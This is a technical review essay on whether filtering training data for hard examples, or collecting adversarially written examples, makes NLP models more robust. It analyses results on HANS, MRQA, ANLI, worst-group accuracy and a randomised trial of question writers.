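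To test for the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs generated from templates. The hypotheses all use words from their premises, but only half follow from them. Four models trained on MultiNLI answered "entailment" almost every time. On the pairs where that answer was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, got 0% on pairs that just swap subject and object. It does well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. Adding HANS-like examples to that data made the problem less severe.

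These counts show why filtering is appealing. If a filter removed nine tenths of the 2,158 supporting pairs and kept all the exceptions, about 216 pairs would support the rule and 261 would contradict it, so the rule would be right only 45% of the time. Real filters are much less precise, partly because they have to work without a description of the shortcut.

### Four ways to find the exceptions

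AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) removes examples that are too predictable. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) first train a RoBERTa model on a tenth of the data and use it to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. They then split these examples at random many times, each time training a simple linear classifier on one part and testing it on the other. An example's predictability score is the share of its tests in which the classifier labels it correctly. The algorithm deletes the highest-scoring examples and repeats the splitting and scoring on the rest until the dataset is small enough or no remaining example is very predictable. On SNLI, this reduced 550,000 pairs to 182,000.

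Dataset cartography also deletes data, but it uses the training record of a full-sized model. Swayamdipta's team trained a new model on only the most ambiguous third of the examples, those with the highest variability.

Just Train Twice (JTT) keeps all the data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a model for a short time, list the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model that counts those examples λ times:

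loss = λ × (sum of losses on the listed examples) + (sum of losses on all the others).

The first round has to be short because a model that trains for long enough may fit every example and leave the list empty.

Training on forgettable examples uses a weaker model to choose the data. An example is "forgettable" if the model gets it right on one pass through the data and wrong on a later one, or never gets it right. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, tracked this for a model that ignores word order and found 63,390 forgettable pairs in MultiNLI. They fine-tuned BERT for three passes on all of MultiNLI, then for three passes with smaller updates on the forgettable pairs.

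The forgettable pairs tend to contradict the overlap shortcut. Across MultiNLI, premise and hypothesis share more words when the label is entailment (an average overlap of 0.33, against 0.22 for other labels). Among the forgettable pairs this reverses, to 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for the rest. BERT's last passes are therefore over data in which higher overlap is slightly associated with non-entailment.

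### Gains on hard tests, little change on ordinary ones

The table compares each model with one trained normally on the full dataset. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing, and in FEVER whether evidence supports a claim. The hard tests for these tasks are designed to expose models that rely on misleading text, word overlap or the claim alone, respectively. NLI Diagnostics sorts its questions by the kind of linguistic or general knowledge they require.

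| Method and training data | Ordinary test | Score | Hard test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartography, SNLI | SNLI | 92.0 → 92.2 | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8 → 63.5 |
| Cartography, MultiNLI | MultiNLI, mismatched | 90.1 → 89.3 | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0 → 66.9 |
| Cartography, QNLI | QNLI | 93.7 → 93.8 | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7 → 83.9 |
| Forgotten examples, MultiNLI | MultiNLI, matched | 84.4 → 83.1 | HANS | 62.9 → 70.5 |
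| Forgotten examples, QQP | QQP | 90.9 → 89.0 | PAWS | 34.5 → 48.8 |
| Forgotten examples, FEVER | FEVER | 86.1 → 87.1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.7 → 61.0 |

Scores rose on every hard test and changed by less than two points on the ordinary ones. The size of the dataset doesn't explain the gains. A model trained on a random third of SNLI scored 60.4% on NLI Diagnostics, worse than one trained on the full data, and a second round of BERT training on random MultiNLI pairs changed the HANS score by only 0.7 points.

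A weakness of the "ordinary" column is that nearly all of its tests come from the same source as the training data. The exception is the mismatched part of MultiNLI, which covers genres missing from the training set, but even this is a very mild shift. The score on it fell by 0.8 points. The NLI figures for cartography are also the best of three runs, so differences of a point or two are hard to trust.

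One result in *Dataset Cartography* doesn't fit this pattern, because the gain came on the easier test. The paper also trained a model on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about which of two people or things a sentence means, and tested it on an older collection of the same kind. WinoGrande's test questions had been filtered with AFLite, so the familiar test was the harder one. Training on the ambiguous third of WinoGrande raised the score on the older, unfiltered collection from 86.0% to 87.6% and lowered it on WinoGrande from 79.7% to 78.7%. The model improved on the unfamiliar collection even though it already did well there, as one would expect from a real gain in robustness.

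Later results with a stronger model were less encouraging. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023), in *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, repeated the cartography selection with DeBERTa-large. When they trained on SNLI, selection raised the ANLI score from 32.2% to 33.7%, but both are about what random guessing among three labels would give. When they trained on ANLI, keeping only the ambiguous, more difficult third lowered the score on SNLI from 85.4% to 82.0% and on ANLI itself, a hard test, from 55.4% to 51.2%.

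Sar-Shalom and Schwartz got better results when they kept the whole dataset and included the most variable quarter of it three times. Together with a new way of measuring variability, this improved the score on all 14 of their tests, though the gains were small, averaging 0.35 points on familiar data and 0.95 on unfamiliar data.

### Worst-group accuracy

Liu and colleagues measure success in a way that makes the trade more visible. They divide the test data into groups by label and by whether a suspected shortcut is present, and report the accuracy of the group that does worst:

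worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over groups g, of accuracy(g).

In MultiNLI, the shortcut is a negation word in the hypothesis, which often occurs with the contradiction label. Dividing examples by the three labels and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word gives six groups. A normally trained model gets 94.5% accuracy on contradictions with a negation word, where the shortcut helps, and 67.9% on neutral pairs with one, where it points to the wrong label.

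JTT raised the worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6% but lowered the average from 82.4% to 78.6%. This is possible because the average weights each group by its size:

average accuracy = Σ (share of group g) × accuracy(g).

Neutral pairs with a negation word are about 1% of the training data. If the test data have a similar mix, a rise of 4.7 points in that group adds only about 0.05 points to the average. For the average to fall by 3.8 points, the other 99% must have lost nearly four points on average. Whether this trade-off is an improvement depends on how much the small group matters. It may matter a great deal in a filter for toxic comments, where the small groups may be harmless comments that mention a religion or a race.

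The gains were larger on images. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a shortcut. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

A further experiment on Waterbirds counts against the idea that hard examples are especially useful. Liu and colleagues replaced each example on JTT's error list with a random example from the same group, such as another waterbird on land, which the first model might have found easy. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. So the errors are useful mainly for finding under-represented groups, and almost any examples from those groups work about as well. The errors don't find the worst group very well on MultiNLI, where only 2.2% of the examples on the list belong to it.

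Simpler methods sometimes work as well. Liu and colleagues note that on a dataset of online comments, balancing the class labels matches the performance of a method that is given every example's group. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also cites work in which class balancing alone improved accuracy on weak groups.

JTT also requires group labels, if only for a small validation set, so someone has to suspect the shortcut before the method can remove it. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy instead of using these labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%.

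### What a gain on HANS can show

HANS tests for only one family of shortcuts, so a better score on it shows that the model relies less on those shortcuts. A better score is weak evidence that the model understands entailment better in general, and the results on other tests show that this limitation is serious.

AFLite had the most impressive HANS results, but Le Bras and colleagues scored only the pairs for which "entailment" is wrong. On these pairs, accuracy rose from 88.4% to 94.1% for general word overlap, from 28.2% to 46.3% when the hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise, and from 21.7% to 38.5% when it is a complete clause, though the last figure varied widely between runs. A model that had become more reluctant to answer "entailment" would improve on all three even if it were no better at judging whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

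Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found something similar with their own method. Before the extra training, BERT could already separate many of the HANS entailments from the non-entailments, but only if the cut-off probability for predicting "entailment" was set extremely high. The extra training moved the best cut-off to the usual 0.5. At least some of the gain therefore comes from a change in how readily the model predicts entailment, much like the change in strictness that seemed to move the INLI-I and SciTail results in opposite directions.

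The gains from training on forgotten examples did not extend to ANLI, a group of stress tests or MultiNLI-hard, the part of MultiNLI that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suspected that their weak model, which ignores word order, was finding the wrong examples for MultiNLI-hard. When they picked the examples with a hypothesis-only model instead, the MultiNLI-hard score rose from 76.5% to 78.0%, so the benefit depended on matching the weak model to the shortcut.

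AFLite's benefits were almost as concentrated. Le Bras and colleagues also tested four categories of NLI Diagnostics and three groups of stress tests, with baseline scores from 51.8% to 79.8%. Four of these seven scores rose and three fell, and the average change was less than a tenth of a point. The ANLI results suggest a broader benefit. After further training on ANLI's own data, the model first trained on filtered SNLI scored 65.1% on the first round, against 58.5% for the model first trained on all of SNLI. It also led by 0.8 and 2.7 points on the second and third rounds. Word overlap alone can't explain these differences, although ANLI's writers were attacking models that relied on many of the same shortcuts.

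*Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023) comes closest to separating shortcuts from difficulty. Stacey and Rei trained a very small model, TinyBERT, on SNLI to imitate a larger one, and gave extra weight to the examples that the small model got wrong. Its score on SNLI-Hard rose from 60.0% to 65.9%, but its scores on the two parts of MultiNLI fell from 57.7% to 55.9% and from 55.8% to 54.1%. The scores are averages over ten runs, and all three changes are statistically significant.

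For a model this small, MultiNLI was slightly harder than SNLI-Hard, and all three tests would fall below a 70% line. Difficulty matching would therefore predict a gain on MultiNLI too. The shortcut explanation fits much better, because SNLI-Hard consists of pairs on which SNLI's shortcuts fail. However, SNLI-Hard also comes from the same source as the training data, so the model may have learned about difficult photo captions in particular.

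Weakening one shortcut can also strengthen another. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested three methods for removing shortcuts and found that a model may come to rely more on a bias the method doesn't target. This is unsurprising if the data contain several easy cues and training discourages only one. A HANS score won't show this if the new cue is unrelated to word overlap.

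### When filtering makes both kinds of test worse

Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, report an NLI result that doesn't fit the pattern of gains on hard tests and no change elsewhere. They compared AFLite with three alternatives: adding a second dataset, altering existing examples, and changing the training method. AFLite had the highest average accuracy on unfamiliar data (65.75%, against 61.74% for ordinary training) but by far the lowest accuracy on SNLI (62.6%, against 89.6%).

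The size of the SNLI loss is doubtful. Nine of the ten scores behind the 65.75% average are identical to those Le Bras and colleagues had published for their 182,000 filtered pairs. The 62.6% also appears in their paper, but it is for a model trained on a smaller selection of 92,000 pairs and tested on SNLI questions that had also been filtered. So the 27-point drop seems to be between an ordinary test and a much harder one. People also do worse on the filtered questions, scoring 77.8% instead of 88.1%.

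Filtering probably does cause some real loss of accuracy. Gokhale and colleagues made small changes to SNLI test pairs, such as swapping characters or replacing words with similar ones, and accuracy on the changed pairs was 64.3% with filtering and 79.7% without. All of the gain on unfamiliar data comes from HANS. The seven other scores in the average fell by a mean of 0.07 points.

Their results on other tasks are stronger evidence against filtering. For question answering, Gokhale and colleagues trained a model to guess answers from a passage without seeing the question, and kept the 10% of examples on which it did worst. Training on only this tenth lowered the score from 63.8% to 49.6% on familiar questions, and from 32.9% to 21.4% on average across six unfamiliar datasets. On DROP, one of the hardest, the score fell from 20.1% to 9.3%. Filtering handwritten digits lowered accuracy from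 98.4% to 95.3% on the familiar test and from 46.0% to 33.7% on three unfamiliar ones.

Throwing away nine tenths of the data would hurt almost any model, and the question-answering experiment didn't include a random tenth for comparison. The digit experiment did include random samples of equal size, and models trained on them were more accurate on unfamiliar digits than models trained on the filtered samples. Le Bras and colleagues got a more favourable result for filtering with photographs. A model trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A, and one trained on a random 40% scored 8.5%. Training on all of ImageNet gave 20.6%, so filtering was better than discarding data at random, but keeping all the data was better than either.

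Models seem to need some easy examples to learn. In *Dataset Cartography*, models trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or on smaller ambiguous subsets, performed no better than chance, even though models could learn from random subsets of the same size. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones fixed this. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained BERT only on its own forgettable examples. It reached 49.6% on MultiNLI, compared with 74.7% when trained on the same number of random pairs.

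Training on harder examples can also mean training on more bad labels. Dataset Cartography trained a simple detector of labelling errors and checked 50 of the SNLI pairs it flagged, most of them hard to learn. About three quarters were mislabelled or too ambiguous to judge, compared with 4% of the pairs it passed. Some of the ambiguous examples that the paper recommends are odd too. One WinoGrande sentence says that Kayla dated more people at once than Betty because one of them was in an exclusive relationship. The official answer is Kayla, although Betty makes more sense.

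### Difficulty and coverage in large language models

Most of these experiments used BERT, RoBERTa or similar models to choose among a few labels. Selecting hard data for large language models, which have to write their answers, has given poor or mixed results. *Rethinking Data Selection*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tested several difficulty scores for choosing data to fine-tune Llama-3-8B and OLMo2-7B. On text-generation tasks, difficulty-based selection always did worse than random selection.

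The explanation offered there is that hard examples tend to come from a narrow part of the data, while a random sample covers the data broadly. A method that groups similar examples and chooses some from each group did as well as random selection or better. Poor coverage would also explain some of the older failures, since a filter that keeps a tenth of a question-answering dataset can easily remove whole types of question. Uncertainty sampling with GPT-4o-mini carried less of this risk because it replaced only 15% of the training file.

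How hard the training data should be also seems to depend on how much of it there is. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) finds a best level of difficulty for a given amount of data, but no level that is best in general. That fits the WinoGrande result, where the most ambiguous third of the data made a good training set, but the model learned nothing from the most ambiguous sixth.

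In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (ICML 2025) reports that overly difficult pairs made four language models worse, and that models with more capacity could handle harder pairs. Removing the hardest pairs raised the models' win rates on a standard comparison of chatbot answers by 9 to 16%. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, describes the research on this question as contradictory, with some studies favouring easy pairs and others hard ones.

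*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) still filters out easy data. It drops training sequences that a language model has already fitted, so that the rest of fine-tuning concentrates on what the model handles badly. The paper reports better results after the later stages of training. Unlike AFLite, which deletes predictable examples before the final model sees any of them, TailSFT lets the model learn from the easy data first.

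## A randomised trial of questions written to fool a model

Filtering can only choose among existing examples, but adversarial data collection creates new ones by paying people to write questions that a model gets wrong. Researchers often compare such data with an older dataset that had different writers and instructions, and either difference could explain a gain. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed most of these differences by assigning the writers at random. Their models are now old, but the trial is still unusually good evidence of how adversarial data affects a model, and much of that evidence is in the detailed scores.

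### The same passages with and without a model to fool

In the trial, a model reads a passage and answers a question by selecting part of the passage. The passages were the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and each worker wrote five questions for every passage they saw. One group of workers tried to fool BERT, and a second tried to fool ELECTRA, another language model. A third group had no model to fool. Kaushik and colleagues had already fine-tuned both models on 23,100 examples from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

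In all, 741 people wrote about 150,000 questions. They all earned 75 cents for five questions, and writers in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of the bonus and of trying to fool a model.

To compare the questions fairly, the team used every passage on which at least one question had fooled the model, and took the same number of questions per passage for each of three training sets. If two of a passage's five questions had fooled the model, the "fooled" set got those two, the "random" set got two picked at random from all five, and the standard set got two from the group that wrote without a model. Each set had about 11,300 questions in the BERT comparison and about 14,600 in the ELECTRA comparison. The team fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on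 each set.

### Gains on adversarial tests and losses on ordinary ones

Three of the tests, D_BiDAF, D_BERT and D_RoBERTa, came from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020). Each is named after the model its question writers had to fool, and BiDAF is the oldest and weakest of the three models. The other twelve tests came from MRQA, a 2019 competition on answering questions from unfamiliar sources. The question writers for one of these, DROP, also worked against a model.

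The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores (the percentage of answers identical to the official one) after training on the sets from the BERT comparison. It lists the tests from hardest to easiest for the model trained on standard questions.

| Test set | Written to fool a model | Standard | Random | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_RoBERTa | Yes | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| D_BERT | Yes | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
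| DROP | Yes | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| SearchQA | No | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| RACE | No | 29.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| TextbookQA | No | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| D_BiDAF | Yes | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| DuoRC | No | 41.1 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| BioASQ | No | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| NewsQA | No | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | No | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| Natural Questions | No | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| HotpotQA | No | 52.0 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
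| SQuAD | No | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| Relation Extraction | No | 72.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 |

Training on the questions that fooled BERT raised scores by 6 to 10 points on all four tests written to fool a model, but lowered them on all eleven others, by 7.3 points on average. The effect on ordinary tests was worse than in the fine-tuning study, where scores on them just did not improve.

The same trade-off appeared on the trial's own held-out questions, where both kinds of question were about the same passages and came from the same pool of writers. RoBERTa did better on the kind of question it was trained on, by about the same margin in each case. On new questions written to fool a model, it scored 49.2% after training on such questions and 42.9% after training on standard ones. On new standard questions, it scored 67.9% and 74.4%, respectively.

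For the other two models, the losses are clearer than the gains. After training on fooling questions, BERT did worse on all twelve MRQA sets. The drop was significant on nine of them and exceeded ten points on six of those nine. BERT gained only 1.9 points on D_RoBERTa and 0.6 on D_BERT, and lost 5.0 on D_BiDAF. ELECTRA's results were similar on these three tests and varied widely between runs. Kaushik and colleagues describe adversarial data as generally better on adversarial tests, but with the fooling questions alone, only RoBERTa improved consistently and by a large margin.

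The questions written to fool ELECTRA had smaller effects. They raised RoBERTa's scores on the three tests from *Beat the AI* by 4 to 6 points and lowered its average on the eleven ordinary sets by 2.7 points.

### Equally hard tests that moved in opposite directions

SearchQA, which takes its passages from a search engine, and D_BERT are about equally hard for RoBERTa after standard training, with scores of 24.9% and 20.0%. After training on questions written to fool a model, RoBERTa's score fell to 15.3% on SearchQA and rose to 30.2% on D_BERT. Its score on DROP started within half a point of its SearchQA score and finished almost 19 points higher. D_BiDAF and DuoRC also started close together, at 40.0% and 41.1%, but the score on D_BiDAF rose 6.3 points while the score on DuoRC fell 9.7.

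If hard training data helped on tests of similar difficulty, scores on the two tests in each pair should have changed by similar amounts. Training on the questions written against ELECTRA also affected the first pair unevenly, though the gap was smaller. The score on D_BERT rose from 22.7% to 27.4%, while the score on SearchQA went from 24.4% to 24.0%. So a low score alone doesn't predict where adversarial training will help.

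D_BERT and SQuAD use the same stock of Wikipedia passages, and the training data also comes from Wikipedia. SQuAD's score still fell by 6.4 points, so the unfamiliarity of SearchQA's passages doesn't by itself explain why its result differed from D_BERT's. A better defence of difficulty matching is that SearchQA is hard for a different reason, perhaps because its passages are messy rather than because its questions are clever. That may well be true, but it abandons the simple version of the explanation, since training would then have to match the source of the difficulty rather than its level.

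In all four tests where scores improved, people wrote the questions while a model was trying to answer them. Filtering questions with a model after they are written doesn't seem to be enough. HotpotQA's questions went through some filtering of this kind, and the score on that test still fell by 5.5 points.

### Trying to fool the model mattered more than succeeding

The "random" set shows that little of the gain depended on the questions being hard for models. Before any training on the new questions, RoBERTa fine-tuned on Natural Questions answered 32.7% of the standard test questions correctly, 28.6% of the random ones and 7.3% of the fooling ones. The random questions were only about four points harder than the standard ones, yet training on them raised the D_RoBERTa score by 8.5 points, compared with 9.1 for the fooling questions. It also raised the scores on D_BERT, D_BiDAF and DROP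 by more than training on the fooling questions did.

The random set also hurt performance less. In the BERT comparison, all three models scored higher on each of the twelve MRQA sets when trained on the random set than on the fooled set. RoBERTa's average score on the eleven ordinary sets fell by 2.6 points with random questions, about a third of the drop with fooling ones. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

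One likely reason is that some of the questions counted as fooling the model are flawed. If a writer marks the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the writer still earns the bonus. Checkers looked at about a fifth of the questions, and the team discarded all the work of anyone with too many errors, but some poor questions got through. One that fooled BERT was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which needs two answers when the model can mark only one. In *Beat the AI*, the share of test and validation questions that at least one of three other people could answer fell from 88% to 83% as the model in the loop got stronger. The same problem spoiled misclassified sampling in the fine-tuning study, where over half the selected labels looked wrong.

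Trying to fool a model also changed what people asked about. In the BERT comparison, 148 of the held-out questions in the standard set began with "when", compared with 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. For "who", the counts were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, and writers who noticed this would have asked about other things.

Some writers moved on to questions about numbers. In samples of 100 questions, 7 of the standard ones needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of the random ones and 11 of the fooling ones. DROP tests this kind of reasoning, and RoBERTa's gains on it follow the same order, at 13.7 points with random questions and 9.7 with fooling ones. But the samples are small, and in the ELECTRA comparison RoBERTa still gained 6.6 and 2.8 points on DROP without any excess of numerical questions. More practice with numbers probably explains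 only part of the DROP result.

The change in questions also complicates the argument about shortcuts. A model can often answer a "when" question by picking the only date in the passage. Training on fewer such questions might make it rely less on this shortcut, which would help on tests designed to defeat the shortcut and hurt on ordinary tests where it works. But a model trained on fewer questions about dates and people would also get worse at ordinary questions about them simply because it had seen fewer. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right, and under either one the model has hardly become more robust in general.

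### Adding the original data

Kaushik and colleagues also trained on the new questions together with the 23,100 original ones. This narrowed RoBERTa's average deficit against standard questions on the eleven ordinary sets, from 2.6 to 1.3 points with random questions and from 7.3 to 6.3 with fooling ones. Comparing the mixtures with the original data alone shows what each addition contributed:

| RoBERTa's training data | Held-out original questions | D_RoBERTa | Average of 11 ordinary sets |
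|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 73.5 | 15.7 | 47.4 |
| Original + standard | 73.0 | 16.1 | 48.4 |
| Original + random | 72.8 | 24.6 | 47.1 |
| Original + fooled | 72.6 | 25.2 | 42.1 |

Training on an additional 11,300 questions that had fooled BERT lowered the model's score on unfamiliar ordinary questions by more than five points. A researcher who had tested the model only on familiar and adversarial data would have missed this, because they would have seen a nine-point gain on the hard questions and almost no loss on the original test.

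Training on fooling questions doesn't always lower scores on the eleven ordinary sets. With the questions written against ELECTRA, the mixture containing fooling questions averaged 48.5% on those sets, slightly above the original data alone. The mixture with standard questions did better still, at 50.6%.

### Three more favourable studies

*Beat the AI* itself reported much better results for adversarial training data. Bartolo and colleagues collected 10,000 training questions against each of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and compared them with 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. These are RoBERTa's exact-match scores:

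| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | D_BiDAF | D_BERT | D_RoBERTa | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 68.6 | 43.9 | 37.7 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Written against BiDAF | 64.8 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 44.5 |
| Written against BERT | 59.5 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 56.2 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 30.2 | 41.2 |

The gains on adversarial tests are about twice as large as in the randomised trial. Training on the questions written against BiDAF, the weakest adversary, also raised the score on Natural Questions, an ordinary but unfamiliar test, by 4.5 points. Among the adversarial sets, these questions gave the best result on every test except D_RoBERTa, so harder questions were not better training data in general, even for most of the hard tests.

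The two studies conflict less than their summaries make it seem. Bartolo and colleagues did not collect new standard questions from their own writers, so their comparison also reflects differences between those writers and SQuAD's. Their only ordinary test from an unfamiliar source was Natural Questions. In the randomised trial, this was one of the few ordinary test sets on which models trained on randomly sampled adversarial questions did about as well as models trained on standard ones.

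Adding the questions written against RoBERTa to all 87,600 SQuAD questions raised RoBERTa's D_RoBERTa score from 16.1% to 34.7% and barely changed its SQuAD score (73.2% and 73.5%). This is encouraging, but SQuAD was a familiar test because the model had trained on other SQuAD questions, and the trial's mixtures also showed almost no loss on familiar tests.

*Adversarial NLI* has the same limitation. Nie and colleagues replaced about a sixth of 943,000 SNLI and MultiNLI training pairs with an equal number of their own adversarial pairs. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three ANLI rounds rose from 48.0%, 24.8% and 31.1% to 73.3%, 42.4% and 40.5%, while its SNLI and MultiNLI scores moved by no more than 0.1 points. The gains were almost all on the hard tests, but the training data included pairs from all of these sources, so none of the tests involved much of a distribution shift. When the team trained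 RoBERTa on ANLI alone, it scored 83.5% on SNLI, about nine points below a model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI.

The same paper's stress tests, which target particular weaknesses of NLI models, provide a second comparison of equally hard tests. RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER-NLI scored 62.1% on numerical reasoning, 61.9% on negation and 67.9% on word overlap (the last two on the versions matched to MultiNLI's training genres). Adding ANLI raised the numerical reasoning score to 80.6% but left negation at 62.2% and word overlap at 67.4%. In a sample of ANLI's first two rounds, 38% and 32% of the pairs involved numbers or quantities. As with DROP, the improvement came where the adversarial writers had concentrated. This experiment added data instead of replacing it, but the extra volume evidently did not help with negation or word overlap.

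Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that a single round of collection, as in the randomised trial, was too short. They ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on just ten paragraphs, with no model, a fixed model, or a model retrained after every round. Each method produced about 7,000 verified examples. The main test set had about 1,000 examples on the same paragraphs. The researchers wrote most of these without a model in the loop, aiming for variety and difficulty.

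Standard data gave the best model for the first four rounds. By the twentieth, training on the data written against the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on standard data. So, given enough rounds, adversarial data can help on questions that nobody wrote to fool a model. ALBERT, a model that played no part in collecting the data, also did better with it, scoring 85.8% compared with 83.1% on standard data.

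The improvement was limited to the ten paragraphs. On HANS and the mismatched part of MultiNLI, the models from all three methods scored about the same as each other and as the model they started from. The HANS result is hard to reconcile with the shortcut explanation. When nearly all the words of a hypothesis appeared in the premise, the label was entailment 54% of the time in the standard data and 47% in the data from the retrained model, so the adversarial data gave less support to the rule that overlap means entailment. HANS tests that rule, yet scores on it didn't improve. Perhaps 7,000 examples were too few to change what the model had learned from three large datasets, but the benefit came from covering the ten paragraphs more thoroughly, with longer and more varied hypotheses.

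### Language models as the adversarial writers

More recent work mostly replaces the human writers with a model. An early example, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), expanded a human-written adversarial dataset into a much larger synthetic one, then filtered or relabelled the questions. Adding these questions to the training data improved results on nine of the twelve MRQA sets, where the randomised trial had found losses. People fooled the resulting model 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for one trained without synthetic data. Better-checked answers or the large number of extra questions might explain the gains on these ordinary sets.

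Nobody seems to have repeated the randomised trial with large language models. The closest results from 2025 use these models to write the data but still train small, older ones. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) added machine-written variations to SNLI, making up 0.5% of the training data for a small version of ELECTRA. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points on SNLI's test set, to 89.1%, but by 2.9 points on a new set of machine-written variations, to 87.9%. The new set wasn't very hard, since the model scored 85% on it without the added examples, but accuracy still rose more on the test that resembled those examples.

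*VAULT* (2025) reports improvement on both ordinary and adversarial tests. RoBERTa-base scored higher on SNLI, ANLI and MultiNLI after training on about 6,600 adversarial NLI pairs, written by a language model and checked by people, than after training on 685,000 untargeted synthetic pairs. But the baseline scores are odd, because the model trained on the untargeted pairs got 77% on ANLI and 58% on MultiNLI, whereas the larger RoBERTa in Nie's experiments scored about 54% and 91%. Until someone explains why the baseline did better on the adversarial test, the result is weak evidence that machine-written adversarial data avoids the losses in the randomised trial.

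## Experiments that cross training difficulty with test difficulty

The test sets compared so far differ in source, style and type of reasoning as well as in difficulty, so it is hard to isolate the effect of difficulty. In a more direct experiment, researchers sort the questions in one task into difficulty levels, train a separate copy of a model on each level, and test every copy on every level. The results form a grid, with a row for each training level and a column for each test level.

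If difficulty matching explains the gains, they should lie along the diagonal of this grid, where training and test questions are about equally hard, and easy training data should be as narrow in its effects as hard data. If hard examples instead teach something generally useful, the rows for hard training data should show gains in every column. All the questions come from the same source, so the grid can't show how much difficulty matters when the source changes too.

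### Ten levels of difficulty on six benchmarks

Kordi and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 using their IRT scores, which come from the simplest model of that kind. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between a language model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, β:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the example's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The team sorted the examples in each of six benchmarks by difficulty (β) and split them into ten equal bins, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9. They fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, on one bin at a time, then compared each model's accuracy on the other nine bins before and after fine-tuning.

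Gains were largest when the training and test questions were similar in difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bin 0 did well on the neighbouring easy bins, but its performance fell quickly from bin 5 upward. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of tasks on which earlier language models did poorly, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions than before fine-tuning. Training on hard bins often improved accuracy on other hard questions and left easy ones unchanged or worse, much as in the fine-tuning study. Easy training data had the opposite limitation, so poor transfer across difficulty levels was not unique to hard data.

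Flat scores on easy bins are weak evidence for matching training difficulty to test difficulty, because a model that already answers most of those questions correctly has little room to improve. Scores that fall below their starting point are better evidence, and they appeared at both ends of the grid.

Two of the six benchmarks don't fit this pattern well. Scores on ARC, the school science questions, hardly changed anywhere in the grid. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved over a moderately wide range of difficulty, while the Llama models improved on few bins.

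The amount of training data may explain the ARC results. ARC has 1,170 questions, so each bin has only 117. GSM8K and MATH have about 132 per bin, and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, has about 76. Kordi and colleagues also tried two datasets with fewer than 55 questions per bin, saw no real sign of learning, and left them out of the main results. The clearest diagonal patterns they describe come from the two largest benchmarks, BBH with 525 questions per bin and MMLU-Pro with about 1,200. Each model made five passes over its bin. Every run used the same random seed, so we don't know how much the grid would change with a different one.

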